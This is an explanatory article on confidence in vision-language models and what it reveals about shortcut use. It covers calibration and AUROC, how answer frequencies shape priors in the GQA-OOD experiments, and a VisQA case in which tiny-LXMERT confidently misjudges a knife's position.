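# Confident wrong answers in vision-language models and what confidence reveals about shortcut use

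## What a model's confidence is and what counts as a shortcut

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and either produces text or picks an answer. One long-standing task is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a written question about a photograph, such as "What colour is the banana?" Each answer comes with a confidence, which here means any number used to measure how sure the model is of that answer.

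Suppose a photograph shows a green banana and the model answers "yellow" with 94% confidence. *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) uses the banana to explain how this can happen. A model can learn to answer "yellow" whatever the picture shows, because "yellow" is right for most pictures of bananas. The high confidence makes the mistake worse, since most people would take it as a sign that the model had used the picture. Whether it is such a sign depends first on where the confidence number comes from.

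### From scores to probabilities

VQA models of the early 2020s typically chose from a fixed list. The model that Jaunet and colleagues examined computed a probability for each of the most frequent answers in its training data and picked the highest. The standard way to get such probabilities is the softmax function, which takes a raw score z for each of the K answers on the list:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

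If a model gives "yellow" a score of 4, "green" 1 and "brown" 0, the exponentials of those scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 94% for "yellow", 5% for "green" and 2% for "brown", which total 101% because of rounding.

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding ten to all three scores doesn't change them, and a lead of three points always means odds of about twenty to one. The probabilities must also sum to one over the list, so if the banana were purple and "purple" weren't listed, yellow, green and brown would still share the full 100%. Nor do the probabilities show why "yellow" scored 4. The pixels may have produced its lead, or the word "banana" in the question may have produced it alone, because yellow is usually the right answer in the training data.

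Models that chose from a fixed list of answers also transferred poorly to other datasets. *Visual Question Answering*, a survey by de Faria, Bastos and colleagues (2023), describes a benchmarking project in which four well-known models did poorly on datasets with a different range of answers. The project's team recommended systems that generate answers instead.

Current VLMs generate answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary, which contains hundreds of thousands of tokens according to *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026). The probability of the full answer is the product of its token probabilities. If "dark" gets 0.9, and "green" gets 0.8 after "dark", then "dark green" gets 0.72. This product tends to be low for long answers, so many researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities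 instead, which here is the square root of 0.72, or 0.85. For multiple-choice questions, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probabilities of the option labels and rescales them to sum to one. If "A" has 0.60, "B" has 0.15 and the rest lies on tokens that are not options, the confidence in "A" is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80.

The figure depends on a convention, and even more on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept five models' answers to text-only questions fixed and changed only the surrounding prompt. The average token probability of those answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

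### Three kinds of confidence

Answer probability is confidence read from the probabilities of the answer or its tokens, by any of the conventions above. Stated confidence is the confidence given in the model's output, in words or as a number, when someone asks for it, as in "I am 90% sure". Agreement is the share of samples that give the same answer when the model is run repeatedly, say ten times, on the same image and question, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A practical advantage of agreement is that it needs no access to the model's internal probabilities. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts earlier work on language models into the same three categories.

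Some confidence measures combine self-report with token probabilities. Welch and colleagues show a model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and divide the probability of "yes" by the sum of the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

The three kinds of confidence can differ widely for the same answer. Suppose a model writes a few sentences about the green banana before it answers. In one run, it ends those sentences by stating that ripe bananas are yellow, and then gives the token "yellow" a probability of 0.99. When the user asks how sure it is, the model replies "90%". Over ten runs, it answers "yellow" six times and "green" four times, so agreement is 0.6.

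The three figures can differ without any arithmetic error. The 0.99 is conditional on the sentences before the answer in one run, which the other nine runs do not share. The model generated the "90%" as text, so it need not match either of the other figures. If the model answered in one word with no preamble, and sampling followed its unaltered probabilities, the share of runs giving an answer would approach that answer's probability over many runs.

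### Calibration and ranking quality

Researchers evaluate a model's confidence in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Ranking quality is how well the model assigns higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, regardless of the absolute confidence levels.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and accuracy. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here is the sum for ten invented answers, six of them right:

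| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.065 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.17. Zero would be perfect.

The common measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 13 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 4, and the remaining 7 are ties, AUROC is (13 + 3.5)/24, or 0.69. Random ordering would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering would give 1.

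Changing only the confidence on the same ten answers changes both ECE and AUROC. If all ten get 0.60, the ECE is zero because 60% of them are right, but the AUROC is 0.5 and confidence doesn't help identify the four mistakes. If the right answers get 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.97, the AUROC is 1, but average confidence is 0.98 against an accuracy of 0.60, so the ECE is 0.38. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other because ECE depends on confidence levels, while AUROC depends only on their order.

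This happens with real models too. Dang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMBench. Its stated confidence had a slightly better ECE than its answer probability (0.060 against 0.076) but a much worse AUROC (0.70 against 0.91). On another benchmark, the stated confidence of a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had an AUROC of 0.36, which is worse than chance and means that its wrong answers tended to have higher stated confidence than its right ones. The stated-confidence results warrant some caution because Dang and colleagues entered a default of 50 out of 100 whenever a reply left out the number.

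The right measure depends on how the confidence is used. Throwing out doubtful answers requires good ranking, so Welch and colleagues judge confidence by a ranking measure, the prediction rejection ratio. Calibration is needed when someone has to interpret a single score, such as "94%".

However, both measures compare confidence only with correctness, so neither shows whether the model used the image. If 94% of the bananas in a test set are yellow, a model that answers "yellow" with 94% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and it could do this without any visual input.

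### Priors, shortcuts and perception errors

A model's prior is the answer it would give from the question and its training alone, without the image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) separates the prior from what the image shows by asking two questions about the same picture of a blue strawberry. A model should answer "blue" when asked what colour this strawberry is, and "red" when asked what colour strawberries usually are. The prior is correct knowledge about strawberries, and it causes an error only when the model uses it to answer the first question. The picture comes from a set of recoloured objects in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), which asked a model for each object's colour and then picked the new colour at random from the five the model rated least likely.

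Fairly recent models still sometimes answer from priors rather than from the image. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) gave models black-and-white outlines of objects that have a typical colour and asked what colour the object in the image was. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named a colour in 15–25% of cases although the drawings contained none. Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did. The models did not invent a colour for plain geometric shapes, which have no usual colour.

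The prior may be stored partly in the visual half of the model, not only in the language half. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) turned pictures of 708 kinds of object grey and trained simple classifiers to read the usual colour, one of ten, from the internal states of vision encoders, the components that turn pixels into numbers. For one family of encoders, the best accuracy was 42–48%, depending on size, whereas always guessing the most common colour would give 14%. This shows only that the information is available, and a full model might not use it. Still, whether a model used the image is an ambiguous question, because it may use the pixels to recognise a banana and then supply the yellow from memory.

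A shortcut is a pattern that often gives the right answer without the work the question calls for. For example, a model might answer "yellow" whenever it is asked the color of a banana. This would count as knowledge recall in *Chimera* (2025), a study of how models read diagrams, which distinguishes it from "Clever Hans" shortcuts. Those exploit surface patterns in the wording of a question or its options, and are named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' cues. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the open model Gemma4-31B scored 100% on a multiple-choice task with the images removed, compared with 20% for random guessing, because the options had a fixed layout.

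Some shortcuts do use the image. *TopoPerception* (2025) points to objects that tend to appear together. A model that detects a keyboard can say "yes" to a question about a computer mouse without finding one. All these shortcuts survive training because they usually give the right answer. A model that assumes bananas are yellow gives the same answer as one that checks the image, unless the picture shows a banana of another color.

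A model makes a perception error when it answers wrongly because it failed to register what the image shows. For example, the vision encoder may have represented the green banana as yellow because it lay in warm light. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies errors about properties explicitly present in the picture, such as size or facing direction, as perception errors, and failures to draw a valid conclusion from correct facts as reasoning errors. Of 8,573 failures by 24 models on its visual puzzles, it attributes 53% to perception, 41% to "latent inference" and 5% to abstract reasoning.

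*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger share of perception errors on questions that people find easy, at 73% of wrong answers across 18 current models. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and overlooked the detail that made this one different. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge chose the same cause in 84% of cases. That is decent agreement, but a judge of this kind works from the image and the reply. If a model calls a green banana yellow, the judge could equally well attribute the error to misperceiving the color or to the model's prior expectation that bananas are yellow.

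### What counts as reasoning

Reasoning is the natural contrast to a shortcut. In the VQA literature, *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) describes reasoning as algebraically manipulating words and visual objects to answer a new question. For the banana, this would mean finding the object the word refers to, reading off its colour and reporting it. On this view, answers that rest on training statistics are only "educated guesses". Jaunet and colleagues go further and treat reasoning as the opposite of exploiting spurious biases in the training data.

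Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that "reasoning" has various definitions. They adapted theirs from Bottou's *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (2011), which describes reasoning as "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". Bottou meant this to be broad. It covers logical inference, but also simply chaining a character recogniser to a language model to read a page. A system that recognises a banana and then retrieves "yellow" seems to qualify too. The version Kervadec and colleagues use for VQA is narrower because it excludes priors.

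Others doubt that the word "reasoning" fits these systems. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, reviews the definitions in use and finds their meaning unclear. He argues that what looks like reasoning in a language model is a set of statistical regularities from its training data, with no guarantee of logical consistency, and he prefers the term "inference".

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, challenge the contrast between reasoning and pattern matching by arguing that people also reason by matching patterns. They gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models, and both groups made mistakes because of details that should not matter. For example, people were better at working out directions relative to a distant city than relative to a nearby painting. Altering the models' internal activity showed that neurons tied to specific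 content did more than those tied to abstract structure to make the models' answers resemble people's. The study included no such experiment on human brains, so its claim about people rests on their behaviour. If the claim holds, relying on patterns does not by itself disqualify an answer as reasoned.

We can leave much of this open when the question is about the colour of a banana. If we recolour the banana and nothing else in the picture, and the answer changes, then the colour in the image affected the answer, whatever we call the processing in between.

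## How answer frequency becomes confidence: the GQA-OOD experiments

Recolouring a banana in an image can show that its colour made no difference to a model's answer, but not why the model still answers "yellow" with 94% confidence rather than 60%. The explanation starts with how researchers train these models.

### Why a blind guess settles at the answer's frequency

Training adjusts a VQA model's parameters to reduce a loss on pictures paired with questions and correct answers. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for one example equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

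Suppose the training data contain 100 photographs of roses, each with the question "What colour is this rose?", and 90 of the roses are red. Suppose also that the model cannot tell the photographs apart, so it has to give "red" the same probability p every time. If we lump the other colours together, its average loss is

−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

This comes to 0.44 at p = 0.7, 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0.47 at p = 0.99, and the minimum is at exactly p = 0.9. With a softmax, each red rose raises the score for "red" in proportion to 1 − p, and each other rose lowers it in proportion to p. These effects cancel when 90 × (1 − p) = 10 × p, which again gives p = 0.9. By the same reasoning, for any number of answers, a model with no other information has the lowest loss when its probabilities equal the answer frequencies.

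So the model answers "red" to every rose with 90% confidence. Like the model that always answered "yellow" at 94%, it is perfectly calibrated on new photographs with the same mix of colours. But it still gets ten roses in every hundred wrong, with the same 90% confidence as when it is right. A skewed set of answers and an ordinary training loss are enough to produce confident mistakes.

This result holds at the minimum of the loss, which real networks don't reach exactly. A network can memorise its training examples and become more confident than the frequencies warrant, and later training with other objectives can change the probabilities again. Models that generate text are first trained with the same loss, applied to one token at a time, so the relevant frequencies are how often each token follows similar text and images.

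### What the image adds

Suppose the model now gets a little information from the picture. Of 1,000 roses, 900 are red, 20 are blue and 80 are other colours. A poor vision encoder produces a "bluish" signal for half of the blue roses and 5% of the rest, so the signal is ten times as likely for a blue rose as for a red one. The signal appears for 45 red roses, 10 blue ones and 4 of other colours.

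The model cannot distinguish these 59 photographs, so the argument about the loss applies within this group. The loss is lowest when the model assigns "red" a probability of 45/59, or 76%, and "blue" 10/59, or 17%. Red therefore gets the higher probability even though the evidence in the image favours blue by ten to one.

Bayes' rule gives the same result as a sum:

log [P(red | image) / P(blue | image)] = log [P(red) / P(blue)] + log [P(image | red) / P(image | blue)]

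The prior log-odds on the right come from the answer frequencies, and the log-likelihood ratio is the image's contribution. Red has a frequency of 90% and blue 2%, so the prior odds are 45 to 1 for red, or 3.81 as a natural logarithm. The image favours blue by 10 to 1, which subtracts 2.30 and leaves 1.50, or odds of 4.5 to 1 for red. The image would have to favour blue by more than 45 to 1 to change the answer. If it supplies no usable evidence, its term is zero and confidence equals the answer frequency.

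Of the 941 roses outside the bluish pile, 855 are red, so "red" gets 91% there. The model therefore answers "red" to all 1,000 roses, just as the blind model did, and gets all 20 blue ones wrong. The answers alone could not distinguish the two models. The image changes only the confidence, which drops from 90% to 76% for half of the blue roses. In this idealised case, a confidence of 76% would reveal little unless it were compared with the answer's frequency.

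Real models follow the sum only roughly. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open VLMs a question with a photograph and a text passage that supported different answers. They measured each model's preference between the two answers with neither source, with each source alone, and with both. Adding the separate contributions, as Bayes' rule prescribes, explained 48–72% of the variance in the combined preference. Giving text and image their own fitted weights raised this to 69–86%. When the researchers also fitted the prior's weight, it was close to one, as the rule requires, for three of the four models, but only 0.53–0.66 for Qwen3.5. The study varied the quality of the passage and the photograph but did not manipulate the priors, so it supports the additive form more than it tests the role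 of the prior.

### Attempts to take the frequencies away

The first large VQA dataset, from 2015, had skewed answers. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the pictures and mostly asked about things that were there.

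The answers were skewed within each kind of question, so balancing them across the whole dataset would not have helped. The answer to "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, and the answer to "Is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time. Goyal and colleagues therefore asked workers to find a second picture for each question. Workers saw the question, its answer and 24 similar photographs, and picked one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. A model that doesn't see the image must get one of each pair wrong. In the sum above, pairing the pictures brings the prior log-odds between the two answers close to zero.

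The best of the three image-using models that Goyal and colleagues tested, when trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. Its score on the balanced questions rose to 56.1% when it was trained on an equal amount of balanced data, and to 59.1% with the full balanced set, which was about twice as large. For 22% of the questions, however, workers found no suitable partner among the 24 photographs. One reason was that some answers are rare, such as a banana that is not yellow, so the method worked least well where the prior was strongest.

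VQA-CP, short for "VQA under Changing Priors", instead kept the skew in the training questions and gave the test questions a different one in 2018, so an answer common in training for one type of question might be rare in the test. Guo, Nie and colleagues (2020) report in *Loss re-scaling VQA* that BUTD, a widely used model that attends to detected objects, scored 62.1% on the ordinary questions and 38.8% on VQA-CP. A model that received only the question dropped from 43.0% to 16.0%.

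A high score on VQA-CP is hard to interpret. Kervadec and colleagues cite three criticisms by Damien Teney and colleagues. Researchers cannot test the same trained model on both familiar and changed answer frequencies. Several methods exploited the knowledge that answer frequencies in the test are roughly the reverse of those in training. And because there was no separate validation set, researchers usually tuned their methods on the test questions. Robik Shrestha and colleagues examined methods that train a model to attend to the image regions people consider relevant, and found that making it attend to random regions worked at least as well.

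To find out why training favours frequent answers, Guo and colleagues ran a trained BUTD model over its own training questions and compared the loss for different mistakes. In their toy example, "2" is right for 80% of "how many" questions and "4" for 4%. Answering "4" when the truth was "2" tended to cause a large loss, and the reverse mistake a small one, so late in training the model gets little correction for overusing the common answer. This imbalance may well contribute, but it isn't needed to explain the rose example, where the loss treats every example by the same rule and the model favours the majority answer simply because more examples have it.

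Their remedy was to weight the loss by rarity. An answer with frequency f gets the weight (1 − f)/f, which is 0.25 for "2" and 24 for "4". BUTD's score on VQA-CP rose from 38.8% to 47.1%, but its score on the ordinary questions fell from 62.1% to 55.5%. Both changes may come from the weights reversing the model's prior. With a softmax loss, a blind model settles at probabilities proportional to weight times frequency, which is 0.20 for "2" and 0.96 for "4", so it now guesses "4" instead of "2". In practice, Guo and colleagues smoothed the weights, which narrows the gap to 0.66 against 0.96 but still favors "4". Answer frequencies in the VQA-CP test run roughly opposite to those in training, so a reversed prior is an advantage in itself. This arithmetic doesn't directly apply to their main experiments, which used a loss that treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. With the softmax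 loss, BUTD's gain on VQA-CP was about twice as large, at more than 16 points.

### How GQA-OOD separates frequent from rare answers

Kervadec and colleagues built GQA-OOD in 2020 to avoid these problems. OOD stands for "out of distribution", which here means answers that are rare in their context. The team left the training data and its skew unchanged, and sorted the test questions by how common their correct answers were. Researchers could then test one trained model on both common and rare answers, and tune their methods on a validation set sorted the same way instead of on the test set.

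The questions come from GQA, a dataset of about 1.7 million questions on real photographs. A program generated them from scene graphs, annotations that list each picture's objects, their attributes and their relations. GQA also sorts its questions into small groups by question type and subject, so questions about the colour of roses and the colour of violets belong to different groups. This grouping matters because an answer's rarity depends on the question, as with "red", which is common for roses but rare for violets.

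Kervadec and colleagues kept only the groups with clearly uneven answers. They measured unevenness by normalised entropy, which for a group with d different answers of frequencies p₁ to p_d is

ē = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d) / log d

Normalised entropy is 1 when all answers are equally common and approaches 0 when one answer accounts for nearly all the questions. GQA-OOD keeps only groups with a value below 0.9. A group of 90 red, 8 white and 2 blue roses has a normalised entropy of 0.34, so it qualifies. A group with two answers qualifies only if the more common one accounts for more than about 68% of the questions.

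Within each group, an answer belongs to the tail if its count is at most α times the average count per answer, with α set to 1.2. All other answers form the head. The 100 roses have three colours, so the average count is 33.3 and the limit is 40, which puts white and blue in the tail and red in the head. Lowering α restricts the tail to rarer answers. With α at 1.2, the validation set has 33,882 head and 17,163 tail questions, and the test set has 1,733 head and 1,063 tail questions.

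To check whether skewed training data affects tail accuracy, the GQA-OOD study trained BUTD twice, once on GQA's standard training set, which the dataset's makers had partly evened out, and once on equally large samples of the raw questions. With the raw data, overall accuracy was only slightly lower (59.8% versus 60.7%), but tail accuracy dropped from 45.4% to 41.9%, and accuracy on the rarest answers tested dropped from 24.6% to 18.3%. Because the architecture and the amount of data stayed the same, this is the study's most direct evidence that training frequencies cause errors on rare answers.

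### Where the errors fall

The full test covered seven models. Two are blind to the image. "Question Prior" always gives the most common training answer for each broad type of question, and the LSTM is a small neural network that takes only the question as input. The other five models use the image. LXMERT, the strongest, had trained on about nine million image-text pairs before training on GQA.

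| Model | Uses the image | Head accuracy | Tail accuracy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question Prior | no | 24.1% | 17.8% | 21.6% |
| LSTM | no | 34.8% | 24.0% | 30.7% |
| BUTD | yes | 49.1% | 42.1% | 46.4% |
| BAN4 | yes | 51.9% | 47.2% | 50.2% |
| MCAN | yes | 53.4% | 46.5% | 50.8% |
| MMN | yes | 55.5% | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| LXMERT | yes | 57.7% | 49.8% | 54.6% |

Every model did worse on the tail, and LXMERT lost about eight points. The gap is smaller than one might expect if the models simply recited common answers. In that case, the five image-using models would resemble the question-only LSTM, but all of them score far higher than it does on tail questions. However, α = 1.2 defines "rare" loosely, since it includes answers slightly more common than the group's average. As α decreases, tail accuracy falls steadily, to about 30 points below overall accuracy for the rarest answers.

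Wrong answers also come from the head more often when the correct answer is rarer. LXMERT gave a head answer to 25% of the questions whose correct answer was in the tail at α = 1.2, and to 42% at α = 0.3. This rise would be expected if the model adds prior and evidence. An answer in the tail at α = 0.3 has at most 0.3 times the average count and a head answer has more than 1.2 times, so the prior odds always favor a head answer over the correct one by more than four to one. In one validation question, about which kind of clothing is white, the correct answer is "glove". LXMERT and three other image-using models answered "coat", MCAN answered "jacket", and the blind LSTM answered "shirt".

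The error may instead begin in perception, because a model trained on few pictures of white gloves may simply be bad at recognising them. Kervadec and colleagues tested a model that didn't have to recognise anything. Instead of pixels, it received a list of the objects in the picture, with their correct names, attributes and relations. It got the glove example right, and both its accuracy and its rate of confusing tail with head were nearly the same for common and rare answers, even though it was smaller than LXMERT and trained on questions with the same skewed answers.

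So the errors came from skewed answers combined with weak visual evidence, not from skewed answers alone. In the rose example, a strong enough signal for blue would have outweighed any fixed prior. I would not conclude more than that from the flat curve, because a program had generated the questions from the same kind of annotations that this model received as input. Answering many of them was close to looking up an entry in a list. We also cannot tell from a model given perfect labels how much of LXMERT's trouble came from failing to recognise rare things and how much from a strong bias toward common answers.

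### Removing the prior does not supply the evidence

If a model's output is a prior plus evidence, subtracting the prior should leave the evidence. Several methods of the time tried this, and Kervadec and colleagues applied three of them to BUTD. RUBi adds a second branch during training that receives only the question, to absorb the link between questions and answers, and removes that branch for testing. During training, BP multiplies the model's probabilities by the answer frequencies. In log-odds, this product is the sum derived above, with the prior supplied from outside the model, so the model should have to learn only what the image contributes. LM does the same but lets the model adjust how much the frequencies count.

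| Method | Head accuracy | Tail accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BUTD alone | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| with RUBi | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| with LM | 35.9% | 32.2% |
| with BP | 34.5% | 30.8% |

None of these methods raised tail accuracy. The drop in head accuracy makes sense, because without its prior the rose model would answer "blue" for all 59 photographs with the bluish signal and get 10 right, whereas "red" had got 45 right. But by the same logic, accuracy on blue roses should have gone up, and on the real test tail accuracy fell by six to eleven points. The methods seem to have also damaged what BUTD learned from images. Keeping RUBi's extra branch during the test restored both head and tail accuracy to about BUTD's level.

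LM scored 52.0% on VQA-CP, the best result in the comparison, against 40.1% for BUTD, but its tail accuracy on GQA-OOD was ten points below BUTD's. A researcher who saw only the VQA-CP score would have concluded that LM had made the model rely more on the image.

### A rule for telling reasoning from bias

Kervadec and colleagues also tried to label individual answers. Under their rule, a model probably reasoned if it gave a correct answer that is rare in its group, and probably relied on bias if it gave a frequent answer when the correct one was rare. All other answers count as unknown. They used a stricter cut-off for this rule, with α at 0.7 for the tail and a borderline zone between 0.7 and 1.2. They offer the rule as a proxy because there is no record of how the model reached each answer.

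By this rule, LXMERT appeared to reason mostly on questions that ask it to verify a statement, choose between options or combine conditions, and to rely on bias for comparisons and open questions. But the first three kinds of question have two possible answers, so random guessing would get the rare answer right half the time, and each correct guess would count as reasoning under the rule.

The blind LSTM is a harder test because it never received an image, yet it still got 24.0% of the tail questions right. Kervadec and colleagues did not label its answers, and the stricter cut-off would exclude some of the correct ones. But any that remained would count as reasoning about a picture the model did not have.

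The rule can also mislabel perception errors as bias. A model that mistakes a white glove for part of a coat has made a perception error, but the rule labels it as biased if "coat" is a frequent answer. The blue rose in the bluish pile raises the same problem. The image lowered the model's confidence in "red" from 90% to 76%, but the label would be the same for a model that saw no image.

The rule's largest gap is that it leaves correct frequent answers unlabelled, because a model can correctly say a rose is red whether or not it checks the colour. Any rule that uses only frequency and correctness will have this gap. On the validation set, correct frequent answers made up 30.0% of all LXMERT's answers and about 63% of its correct ones. Correct tail answers made up 11.6% of all its answers.

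GQA-OOD does not show whether confidence could fill the gap, because Kervadec and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence. In the idealised model, it could at least partly do so. If the image favours red over every other colour by ten to one, confidence in "red" rises from 90% to 99%, whereas a blind guess stays at 90%. Using this difference would require a well-calibrated model and knowledge of the answer frequencies for each kind of question, because 95% confidence would mean something different for roses than for cars. High confidence also need not indicate a common answer, since *VisQA* contains a case of 95% confidence in the less frequent one.

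### Do frequencies still matter in newer models?

Researchers could count every answer in the training data of the 2020 models. Newer VLMs learn from web-scale text and images that outsiders usually cannot inspect, so direct evidence like that from GQA-OOD is now old. Two 2025 papers, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* and *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, do count how often concepts appear together in training data, but neither tests confidence. The first relates the counts to accuracy, and the second relates them to success at matching images with text.

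Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, come closer. They used WHOOPS, a set of images that defy common sense, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. For each image, they measured how strongly a model preferred the expected answer when it received only the text, which is the prior log-odds in the formula. They then searched a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly web text, for the last few words of the statement and compared how often the expected answer and the answer the image supported came next.

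Across five models, the correlation between these counts and the prior was 0.42–0.47 after allowing for how common each answer word is overall, so models tended to have stronger priors where web text was more one-sided. For the colours of familiar objects, the correlation was only 0.12–0.17, and the researchers' pre-planned test, which required 0.3, failed. The collection was not the training data of any of these models, which could weaken the correlation by an unknown amount.

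In a wider test of eleven models, a stronger prior made the image-supported answer less likely to win, and so did blur or noise. Both effects were clear in ten of the models, and they added up in log-odds, as in the formula. Together they explained only 3–10% of the variation in outcomes on unseen items, so they are poor guides to any single answer. Vankadaru and DuTell also changed the prior directly in three models by putting a sentence before the statement. When the sentence described what is normally the case, the image-supported answer won 16–19% of the time instead of 73–74%. When it said that the image showed something unusual, the figure rose to 76–79%. However, the sentence about the normal case also names the expected answer, and it reduced the image-supported answer's win rate by much more than the change in the prior predicted.

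A similar pattern appears when models fill in a missing word. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five VLMs on 2,839 fill-in-the-blank items. One item pairs the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach" with a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. The researchers measured the prior by how much a model preferred its own text-only guess to the right word. In all five models, a stronger prior was associated with fewer correct completions. They did not count words in training data, so the result links the prior to errors but doesn't show where the prior came from.

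A newer model's confidence may not match an answer's frequency. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions from the balanced dataset that Goyal's team built. Its answer probability averaged 0.999 and was above 0.9 for every answer, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. Part of this high confidence may come from the scoring, because the first token of a very short answer can take almost all the probability after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Whatever the cause, when confidence stays near 1 for both common and rare answers, it can't be compared with their frequencies as it could in the roses example.

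## An undetected knife: 95% confidence in the less frequent answer

A model can also be highly confident in an answer that is usually wrong for that kind of question. Jaunet and colleagues described such a case in 2021 when they presented VisQA, a tool that displays the inner workings of a VQA model as it answers a question. They gave the model a photograph with a knife at the bottom and asked whether the knife was in the top part. It answered "yes" with over 95% confidence. The correct answer was "no", as it is for 67% of similar questions in GQA, the dataset they used.

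The model was tiny-LXMERT, a version of LXMERT with 26 million parameters instead of 212 million. The 95% is its answer probability.

VisQA flags likely bias using much the same rule as the GQA-OOD labels, which mark wrong answers that are frequent. Here the wrong answer was the less frequent one, so the rule does not flag bias.

### How strongly the model favoured "yes"

As in the rose example, the odds after seeing the image are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The model's 95% confidence in "yes" gives odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, and the prior odds are 0.33/0.67, or about 0.49. The likelihood ratio is therefore 19/0.49, or about 39. This confidence would fit an image that favoured "yes" by about 39 to 1, but the image showed that the answer was "no". A model that ignored the image and matched the frequencies would have answered "no" with 67% confidence.

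Neural networks often overstate their probabilities, so 39 may be too high. But general overconfidence can't explain why the answer was "yes". It amounts to multiplying the log-odds by a number above one, which raises confidence in the favoured answer without changing which answer is favoured. For example, tripling the blind model's log-odds for "yes" from −0.71 to −2.12 gives 89% confidence in "no".

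So something other than the frequency of "yes" in the group raised its score, and it may not have been anything in the image. The 33% covers a whole group of questions with a similar topic and task, and "yes" may be a more common answer to this exact wording.

### Tracing the error

LXMERT takes its visual input from a separate object detector, Faster R-CNN, rather than directly from pixels. The detector picks out 36 regions of the photograph and, for each one, passes on 2,048 numbers that describe its appearance and four that give its position. When Jaunet and colleagues displayed these regions, they found none with a suitable box or label for the knife. The model therefore had no sound basis for saying where the knife was, which makes this a perception error. The missed detection does not explain the "yes", however, because a model without evidence about the knife should have defaulted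 to "no".

They next examined the model's attention. LXMERT is a transformer, a type of network that represents each word and each image region as a vector. It updates these vectors repeatedly by mixing in information from the others, and an attention head is a component that decides how much to take from each. For the word "knife", the weight on region j is

α_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / [exp(q·k_1 / √d) + … + exp(q·k_36 / √d)]

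Here q is a vector computed from the word, k_j is a vector computed from region j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax makes the weights add up to one. If one region gets a weight of 0.9, most of the word's new information comes from that region. If each of the 36 regions gets 1/36, the new information is an average over the whole picture.

No attention head in tiny-LXMERT linked the word "knife" to the right place in the photograph. One head spread its attention for the word over many objects, most of them fruit. The model may have answered "yes" because it treated a piece of fruit near the top of the photograph as the knife. Jaunet and colleagues did not test this explanation, so the reason for the answer remained open.

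### The same network with perfect labels

The team suspected that poor detection was a general obstacle, so it trained an "oracle" version of the model on human annotators' object labels instead of the detector's output. The GQA-OOD study used a similar model with perfect labels. On the questions with the rarest answers, the oracle reached about 80% accuracy, against about 20% for the standard model. When given the knife photograph, the oracle answered "no", and one of its heads linked the word "knife" to the knife in the image.

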